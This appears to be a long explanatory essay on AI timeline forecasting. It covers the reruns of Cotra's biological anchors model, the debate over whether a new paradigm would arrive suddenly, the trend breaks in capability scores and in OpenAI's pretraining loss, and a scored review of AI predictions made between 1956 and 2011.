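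Cotra put all the ordinary improvements into a single rate, so she didn't need to name any future idea. She considered separately the chance of a breakthrough that would make an impossible training run feasible. Her main source for the rate was a 2020 study of six image classifiers by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on image benchmarks, whereas nobody could yet test improvements on a human-level system. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

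According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and the true figure was about 200%. Alexander thinks her estimate was too low because it relied on the image study, in which matching AlexNet was an easy target, and efficiency improves faster on harder tasks. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Overall, he reports, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

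A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, covering it takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

years, which is 22 years for a factor of 3.6 and 12 years for 10.7. Correcting only the algorithmic rate, from 1.3 to 3, gives 13 years. (Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because her full model had growth slow down.)

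More detailed reruns give a similar result. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that added the effect of AI speeding up research, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into it in 2025, the answer became 2030. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also reports that new data moves the forecast from Davidson's model to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

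The reruns show how sensitive biological anchors is to the one input that stands for all the unknown ideas. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research criticised the model for treating inputs like this one as fixed values instead of ranges, which made it overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive as early as today's median forecast. The reruns don't establish that the rest of the model was right. The corrected date agrees with current opinion, but human-level AI hasn't arrived to confirm it, and Gundlach's results call estimates like the corrected rate into question.

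Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that a paradigm shift would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such shift had happened by early 2026, and that even reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, were too small a change to count. But Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. This second argument holds up well, because a trend for one approach gives a date only for that approach, and alternatives can only bring the expected date forward.

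AI Futures Project now forecasts by extending the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, instead of relying on comparisons with the brain. It then adjusts for changes in compute, labour and AI's own contribution to research. In 2025 a new version of its model moved the median date for a superhuman coder from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. Most of that change came from modelling AI's contribution differently, so forecasters who extend the same trend can still disagree by years.

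### If language models stop improving

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that extrapolation may work even if language models never reach human level. He says that in the past, new paradigms let scaling continue after the old approach stopped improving with more compute. While language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk a large budget on something else. If progress stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals. He therefore thinks the new paradigm will most likely start where language models stop and improve at the same rate.

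The transformer fits this account only partly. It made scaling easier, but it also sped up progress, because a transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's. Alexander's argument gives good reason to expect companies to look for a replacement quickly, but much less reason to expect the replacement's loss to fall with compute at the same rate.

Byrnes expects a far sharper break. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, will come from a new paradigm closer to how the brain learns. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning algorithm. Its design fits in a small genome, and it enabled people to invent science and build companies without outside help. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered. In his view, language models lack this core ability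 and make up for it with enormous compute and engineering.

He also thinks the new approach will need very little compute, perhaps a single gaming graphics card to train a human-level system. Scaling curves for transformers would not predict how it scales, just as the LSTM's curve did not predict the transformer's.

Byrnes expects the change to be sudden because a system that has to work things out for itself would lack the early usefulness that language models got from imitating human writing. It would look unimpressive beside them until it was nearly complete. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human but little more to make strongly superhuman. He guesses that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, and between zero and two calendar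 years.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagrees, although he doesn't assume that language models will scale to superintelligence either. He expects a poor version of any new paradigm to come before a good one. Developers could combine the poor version with language models, which would blend it into the existing trend. He also expects the first useful version to be inefficient and to run on a huge cluster. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more chips would have trained a system that automates much of AI research.

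Greenblatt adds that a simple core doesn't imply quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to current systems took years of work. He also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to progress through the range of human skill, and he estimates that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

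Byrnes replies that a weak early version is compatible with his view, because no one outside the field would care about it. He doubts that developers could usefully attach parts of it to language models, since he thinks the cortex's algorithm is the part that matters and developers already know about the rest. He even expects imitation to be a hindrance, because a system trained to imitate learns to repeat a puzzling statement instead of asking what it means, as a person would. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from one another's behaviour, and that developers would find some way to use human data if it gave them results sooner.

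Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency only about tenfold since 2018. If so, researchers got close to the transformer's best efficiency fairly quickly, and they might do the same with the next paradigm, without the long wasteful stage that Greenblatt expects. Byrnes calls this weak evidence, and it is weaker still because much of the improvement in language models came from data, which his estimate excludes.

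Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, provided that no larger group has built powerful AI first and that others aren't deliberately holding back. He gives about a 10% chance to the broader possibility of a sudden advance worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He equates such an advance with roughly 400 times more effective compute, well above the transformer's gain of about 77 times by Gundlach's estimate for 2017.

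The available record seems to favor Greenblatt, because the largest advance so far started out modest and grew with scale. But a smooth trend in language models is poor evidence against Byrnes, who expects the trend to stay smooth until the new approach overtakes language models, much as the liners' records did until 1919. A better test would be to track rival approaches separately. Greenblatt's account will look right if one of them spends a year or more on large clusters doing work that is useful but still worse than a language model's.

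## Two trend breaks: reasoning models and pretraining loss

Extending a trend works until its slope changes. A trend break is a lasting change in slope, and two stand out in recent data on language models. Scores on ability tests began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026.

### How to detect a break

Suppose a measure $y$ has been rising by $b$ a year. If the trend breaks at time $\tau$, the later values follow

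$$y = a + bt + J + c\,(t-\tau)$$

where $J$ is a one-off jump and $c$ is the change in slope. After a jump alone, a forecast from the old line stays wrong by the same amount. After a change in slope, the error grows every year.

With a few noisy data points, it is hard to tell $J$ from $c$, or either from chance. A curve with extra parameters can usually fit past data more closely than a straight line, so a closer fit is only weak evidence for that curve. A fairer test is to fit each candidate curve to the earlier data and see which one best predicts the later data.

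Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on eight curves. One was a straight line, one used separate lines for reasoning models and all others, and one was a straight line with an optional bend. The other five curved upwards, and the steepest reached infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. They also checked whether removing any single point would change which curve predicted best.

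One of their measures was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. We can try one step of the procedure on the scores Epoch AI had calculated by September 2026. Take the record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025. A single line through all eleven rises by 12.3 points a year, and a line through the six reasoning models alone rises by 14.0. They give these predictions for the four records of the next six months:

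| Model | Actual score | Single line | Reasoning models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 150.2 | 152.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 151.6 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 152.4 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 154.3 | 157.3 |

The typical error (root mean square) is 1.8 points for the single line and 1.4 for the other. The second line is slightly more accurate overall, but it was less accurate on the first model. Nearly a year after o1, one step of the test could not have shown which line was more accurate.

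### Reasoning models and the 2024 break

Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures: an index of mathematics tests, the ECI, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. On all three, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the evidence for a speedup is stronger than the evidence for a sharp break.

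Epoch AI later estimated that ECI scores rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. In September 2024 the two trend lines were already 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone unnoticed. The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and reward it automatically, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

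The cause of the break is harder to identify than the break itself, because over the same few months developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, letting models do more computation per answer, and having them write out their reasoning.

The trend also broke at different times for different companies. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the ECI scores by developer (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024. Anthropic's didn't change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI led the field after its speedup, so the industry-wide trend was mostly OpenAI's for a while.

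nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic got it later. This has to be a claim about scale, since Anthropic had released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025.

The rival explanation for Anthropic's break is that AI was speeding up its research. METR investigated this inside the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), METR guessed that AI was the main reason progress there had become about twice as fast. Training compute had not been growing any faster, though METR thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

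Even the size of Anthropic's break depends on the curve fitted to the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models. With that jump, the slope after the break is 1.63 times the earlier slope instead of twice. The same post notes that one Anthropic researcher quoted by METR favoured a non-AI factor, whose name is blacked out.

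### OpenAI's loss data and the 2026 break

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the intelligence comes from training a good predictor of text, and that other techniques mostly harness it. The figures are for base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages. They are log-perplexities, another name for the average log-score penalty on each piece of text.

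OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss then hardly changed for almost three years, up to GPT-5.2. It started falling again with GPT-5.3, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

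Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded an unreleased internal model from the fit. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

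Much of the contrast comes from the flat stretch in the middle. A straight line from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026 would fall by about 0.06 a year, less than half the recent rate.

Scaling laws would lead us to expect a slowdown. If effective compute grows by a constant factor $g$ each year, the law $L = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$ implies that

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\alpha \ln g\,(L - L_\infty)$$

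The yearly fall in loss is proportional to how far loss is above the floor, so it should shrink as loss nears the floor. For loss to fall 7.1 times as fast from the same level, $\ln g$ would have to be 7.1 times as large. If effective compute had been doubling every year before the break, it would have had to grow about 137-fold a year afterwards. If it had been growing tenfold a year, it would have had to grow more than ten-million-fold, which isn't believable. So either OpenAI's base models had been gaining effective compute unusually slowly before 2026, or something else changed, such as the exponent $\alpha$ or how closely the training data resembled the test.

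### Why the two breaks appear in different measures

The 2024 break barely shows in the loss data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so can't affect a base model's loss.

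The 2026 break, however, does not appear in the capability measures. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching change in the ECI or its own capability index. In Epoch AI's data, the record in early September was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, while the trend line for reasoning models had reached 165. By late November, Ivanov was citing an Epoch AI trend of 16.6 points a year instead of 14 in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. The slope may therefore have risen since September, but by far less than sevenfold.

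Ivanov's own study helps show how odd this is. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, and fitted ECI scores to loss and release date. At a given loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the total trend for such models. If OpenAI's progress before 2026 had been split the same way, making the part from lower loss seven times as fast should have made its total progress about four times as fast.

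One answer is that lower loss accounted for a very different share of progress at OpenAI. If it had supplied only 5% of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and 2025, a sevenfold increase in that part would have made total progress about 1.3 times as fast, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered a related hypothesis in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how effectively they use a long output, and those that do it well score higher on tests that allow long outputs, even when loss hardly changes.

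Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Techkoll quotes him warning that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised the capability scores of Anthropic's models while barely changing their loss.

According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. The companies used different test data, so we can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their values.

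### Explanations for the faster fall in loss

**Measurement artefact.** Toby Ord, who analysed the Lindy effect, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from how the company measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The blog also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model predicts. Starting with GPT-4o, OpenAI used a larger set of pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so without a correction, the loss of later models would look too high. That could hide some progress in 2024 and make the early trend look too flat, but it couldn't produce a sudden fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

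Another criticism is that OpenAI measured loss on code, and recent models train on more code. Ivanov tested a version of this with three collections of recent text, one from the web, one of code and one mixed. Losses on the three correlated strongly, and the choice of collection hardly affected his main result. But losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly with each other, and OpenAI used only one dataset. An artefact may have exaggerated the break, but it probably didn't create it, especially since Anthropic's data, which differ from OpenAI's, show signs of the same change.

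**Delayed scaling.** gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, the company applied all its accumulated improvements together, then used computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for this, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest runs take three or four months.

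Many methods, like the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs, as Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026). If a company kept collecting such methods while its runs stayed the same size, it would see little benefit until it scaled up, and the stored-up progress would then appear more abruptly.

This explanation fits the long flat stretch, the timing of the break and the calculation above, which requires slow growth in effective compute before 2026. It also fits Anthropic's smoother curve. It doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss may also have started falling faster, so there could be at least one other cause.

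**AI assistance with research.** Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic had told investors that it might soon meet this threshold.

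The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) highlights internal company data in which researchers' use of coding tools rose by about 900% after July, while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. If experiments limit the pace of research, much more code may not speed it up much.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the break to AI speeding up research. dprkay guesses that a better pretraining method takes three to six months to show up in a finished model. If so, AI would have had to speed up OpenAI's pretraining research substantially during 2025 to cause a break in February 2026. AI assistance more plausibly explains why the loss is still falling quickly than why it started to.

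**New algorithms or data.** OpenAI could have found one large improvement or several smaller ones, in its data, its model design, or both. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The gain from newer data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the gain from newer methods to using 3.7 times as much. These experiments cover only the period before the break and are far smaller than OpenAI's, so they can't identify the cause of the break. They do suggest that a large fall in loss doesn't require anything as novel as the transformer.

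Delayed scaling seems to best explain most of the break. The four explanations lead to different expectations for the next models, and a few disclosures would help tell them apart.

| Explanation | What to expect next | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement artefact | No comparable break on other text | Loss per character on several kinds of recent text |
| Delayed scaling | A slower fall once the backlog runs out | Training compute for all 13 models |
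| AI assistance | A fall that stays steep or gets steeper | Dates of the main improvements and AI's share of the work on each |
| New algorithms or data | One large gain, or a steeper scaling curve | Small models trained with 2023 and 2026 methods and data at several compute budgets |

### The cost of missing a break

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. An extrapolator who missed the first break could have predicted a score almost 19 points too low, since Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models reaches only 143.7 by that month. The line doesn't reach 162.5 until May 2029.

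Epoch AI fitted that line to models released as late as February 2025, but a forecaster in August 2024 would have had only five record-setting models from GPT-4 onwards. A line through those five rises by 2.3 points a year and predicts a score of about 133 for June 2026. Starting from GPT-3.5 would have given a steeper line, so the forecast depended heavily on the choice of starting model, which must have seemed minor.

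The jump became visible quickly. In Epoch AI's later scoring, o1-mini was still within the 90% prediction interval around the old trend line in September 2024, but o1 was above the interval by December. The change in slope took longer to establish. In March 2025, METR's original time-horizon report noted that the doubling time might have dropped from seven months to between three and five. *METR Time Horizons* calls that estimate pretty speculative because it rested on six data points.

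In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was 135 days for that year, down from 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. He still judged progress to be only somewhat faster than before. METR later confirmed a much faster trend, with a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models. Epoch AI published its comparison of curves in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models came out.

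For the second break, someone who extended OpenAI's old loss trend from February 2026 would have expected the loss to fall by less than 0.02 by mid-November. METR's new line falls by about 0.12 over those nine months, a drop that would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have made or corrected this forecast, because the company didn't publish the figures until the end of that period. A forecaster who followed the ECI instead would have seen no break.

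Epoch AI's 90% interval for the next record at the start of 2027 is 166 to 176. This accounts for noisy scores and scatter around the trend line, but not for a change in the trend itself. Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a rough estimate of the chance of such a change. The ECI has had one clear break in the 3.75 years since GPT-4, so the chance of another within two years is $1 - 3.75/5.75$, or about 35%. One past break is weak evidence for that number, but ignoring the possibility of another would treat its chance as zero.

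overfeed.news reports that Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76 in autumn 2026, OpenAI would reach that range by spring 2027 at the recent rate of improvement, but not until 2029 or 2030 at the old rate.

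## How to judge old predictions fairly, with the record from 1956 to 2011

Nobody can score a forecast for 2027 yet, so evidence on how well people predict AI has to come from older forecasts. Some AI researchers did promise human-level machines within twenty years, but the common story that the field has been promising them ever since the 1950s depends on which predictions people remember and how they score them.

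### How a track record can mislead

The website AGIRecord collects failed predictions about AI. Such a list can't be used to calculate how often predictions fail, because it leaves out the ones that came true and the ones that aren't due yet. Even a complete list would be misleading for predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. Until it does, every predicted date that has passed was too early, and any accurate predictions are not yet due. The failure rate among predictions that have come due would be 100% even if half of all forecasters had the right date.

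Sceptics can build up a good record just as easily. Suppose that every November from 1957 to 1996, one person predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, and another predicted that it wouldn't. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, so the sceptic was right the first 30 times and the optimist the last 10. The sceptic could have scored that 75% without looking at a chess program. To tell whether a forecaster knew anything, we would have to see whether their predictions changed as the programs improved.

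People also forget correct forecasts when nothing dramatic follows. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes two by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that are much less famous than his colleagues' failed ones. In 1961 Shannon suggested that machines for recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new design, in which groups of components do a job together and no single component has an easily described function. That fairly describes a neural network. In 1963 he said he didn't expect much from simulated nerve cells for "the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and he was right about that too.

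Some predictions are too vague to score. In 1977 John McCarthy, a founder of the field, said that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take between 5 and 500 years. That range is so wide that almost nothing that happens before 2477 could prove it wrong. He also said, jokingly, that AI would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first, which is an early attempt to count the missing ideas.

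Hindsight bias can make a past event seem more predictable than it was, and it affects both judges and forecasters. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) point out that people even misremember their own failed predictions as correct. The three researchers therefore score only what a forecaster wrote at the time, and ask how it would have looked to a reader who didn't know what came next.

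### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, McCarthy, Shannon, Marvin Minsky and IBM's Nathaniel Rochester proposed that ten people spend two months of the following summer studying AI at Dartmouth College. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate ...". The four wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in one summer.

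The conjecture was about an idea and had no date. The promised advance in capability had a deadline, but the proposal gave no test for "significant". KubeDojo's *The Summer AI Named Itself* describes patchy attendance and only one substantial working program, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought with them. By 1957 it had proved 38 of the 52 logic theorems it was tried on. That could count as a significant advance, although Newell and Simon had got the program working before they arrived.

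Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, because every task on its list turned out to be much harder than the four men thought. This seems right about their expectations. McCarthy said in 2006 that the workshop had disappointed him because AI was harder than they had thought. But the verdict is harsh given the proposal's wording, which promised progress on only one of four problems. Armstrong and colleagues also argue that in 1955 this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, because the four men included leading experts on computers and information and had divided the problem sensibly into parts.

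A less famous claim in the proposal is easier to judge. McCarthy and colleagues allowed that existing computers might be too small and slow, but wrote that "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" and blamed people's inability to write the right programs. The IBM 701, which Rochester had helped to design, had 73,728 bits of memory. GPT-3 has over two million parameters for each of those bits, so lack of capacity was a very large obstacle.

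According to the conjecture, a precise description of language would let people program a machine to use it. Machines now use language without such a description. They learned from examples, using a distant descendant of the "neuron nets" that the proposal listed as one of its seven topics.

### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a talk he had written with Newell, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. The talk contained four predictions for the next ten years.

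| Prediction | What it concerned | Outcome by November 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer "will be the world's chess champion", provided that the rules let it compete | A capability, with a date | Missed by about 30 years |
| A digital computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A capability, with a date | Missed |
| A computer will compose music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | A capability, with a date | Unclear, since they didn't name the critics |
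| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs" or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | The form of other people's ideas, with a date | Almost certainly missed, though nobody has a full list of theories to count |

The verdict on the music prediction depends heavily on the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and Simon knew a "competent judge" who found the results interesting, so an optimist could have counted the prediction as true on the day of the talk.

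Small changes to a prediction's wording can matter as much. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) leaves out the last six words of the psychology prediction, so it ends at "qualitative statements". The shortened prediction could hardly have failed, because a theory that isn't a computer program is usually a set of qualitative statements. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full version and report that psychologists and mathematicians attacked the speech.

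Simon also said that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This forecast has no deadline, although people often quote it as a failed one.

These predictions assumed that the field needed no further breakthrough. In 1958 Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw repeated the predictions about mathematics and music, and wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". Simon had warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few", but he didn't widen his dates to allow for it.

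### Dreyfus's criticism

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus checked these predictions two years before they came due. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he saw a repeating pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960 and hadn't improved since. A geometry program had proved that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One expert had praised it for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in ten years, with few results.

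He argued that people rely on a vague awareness of the whole situation, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance for ambiguity, and that digital programs can't reproduce these. Major progress would therefore have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only prototype was the human brain. This forecast was about ideas and capabilities. He predicted which approach would fail and, very roughly, what would have to replace it, but he gave no date.

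Dreyfus was right about the near future. In 1966 an official US committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and none "in immediate prospect", and the government stopped funding the research. But he was wrong about digital computers, which have since won at chess and learned to translate. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the explicit symbols and rules of his day. If so, the success of neural networks partly supports him. Deep Blue counts against him either way, because it beat Kasparov mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves.

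In *AI prediction case study 2 Dreyfus's artificial alchemy*, a commenter objects that Dreyfus always predicted failure, like the sceptic in the chess example, so we can't learn anything from his success. Others reply that Dreyfus, unlike a blanket sceptic, had the right reasons. That is a good reply for 1965, when he explained in detail how people and programs played chess differently.

It is less clear whether anyone should have believed Dreyfus at the time. Armstrong and colleagues think readers had good reason to doubt him, because he was an outsider contradicting the experts. Muehlhauser guesses that 40 hours of study would have brought him close to the sceptics' view, but admits he can't know how the report would have struck him if he hadn't known what happened over the next 50 years. There is also a selection problem. A reader of Armstrong's post announcing the 2014 paper suggested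 that Dreyfus was included only because he had turned out to be partly right. Many other outsiders criticised AI in the 1960s, and we would need to score their predictions too before concluding that outsiders predicted better than experts.

### The claim that AI is always twenty years away

A larger collection of predictions should depend less on which ones became famous. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance.

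Of 62 predictions labelled "expert", 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs and that both might be repeating old mistakes. They also tested and rejected the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of their expected death.

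The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument, and they agreed that this was an error. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

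| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions now differ, though some groups contain very few people, and the differences don't show who is more accurate. Predictions still cluster at around twenty years, but mostly among futurists and people trying to build AGI, who are likely to be optimists.

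Forecasts can cluster around 20 years away without being biased. If human-level AI had a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait would always be about 20 years. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1956 to 2011 without it would be about 15%, so its absence would not be very surprising. But nobody knew the rate, so forecasters should have lengthened their estimates as the years passed without human-level AI.

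The sample also has problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates, surveys entered as single predictions and entries that seemed to come from biased collection, then added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of 1990s futurists, and 23 from one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Most of the predictions date from the last two decades of the period, so they can't show what people "always" said. People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give dates about ten years earlier than similar people do in surveys.

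### Whether early researchers were constantly too optimistic

Muehlhauser went back to the original texts and found that the optimism was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking, guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for such a machine to 1994, give or take ten years. After about 1973, few experts expected human-level AI in the medium term. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the database has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI, all based on extrapolating computing power. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn one another against overselling.

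Some famous quotations are also unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, so the false quotation exaggerated a view he did hold.

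Muehlhauser also defends Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He notes that Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job even when machines do it better, as long as the machines are more useful elsewhere. Simon's sentence therefore still looks like a failed forecast of something close to human-level AI.

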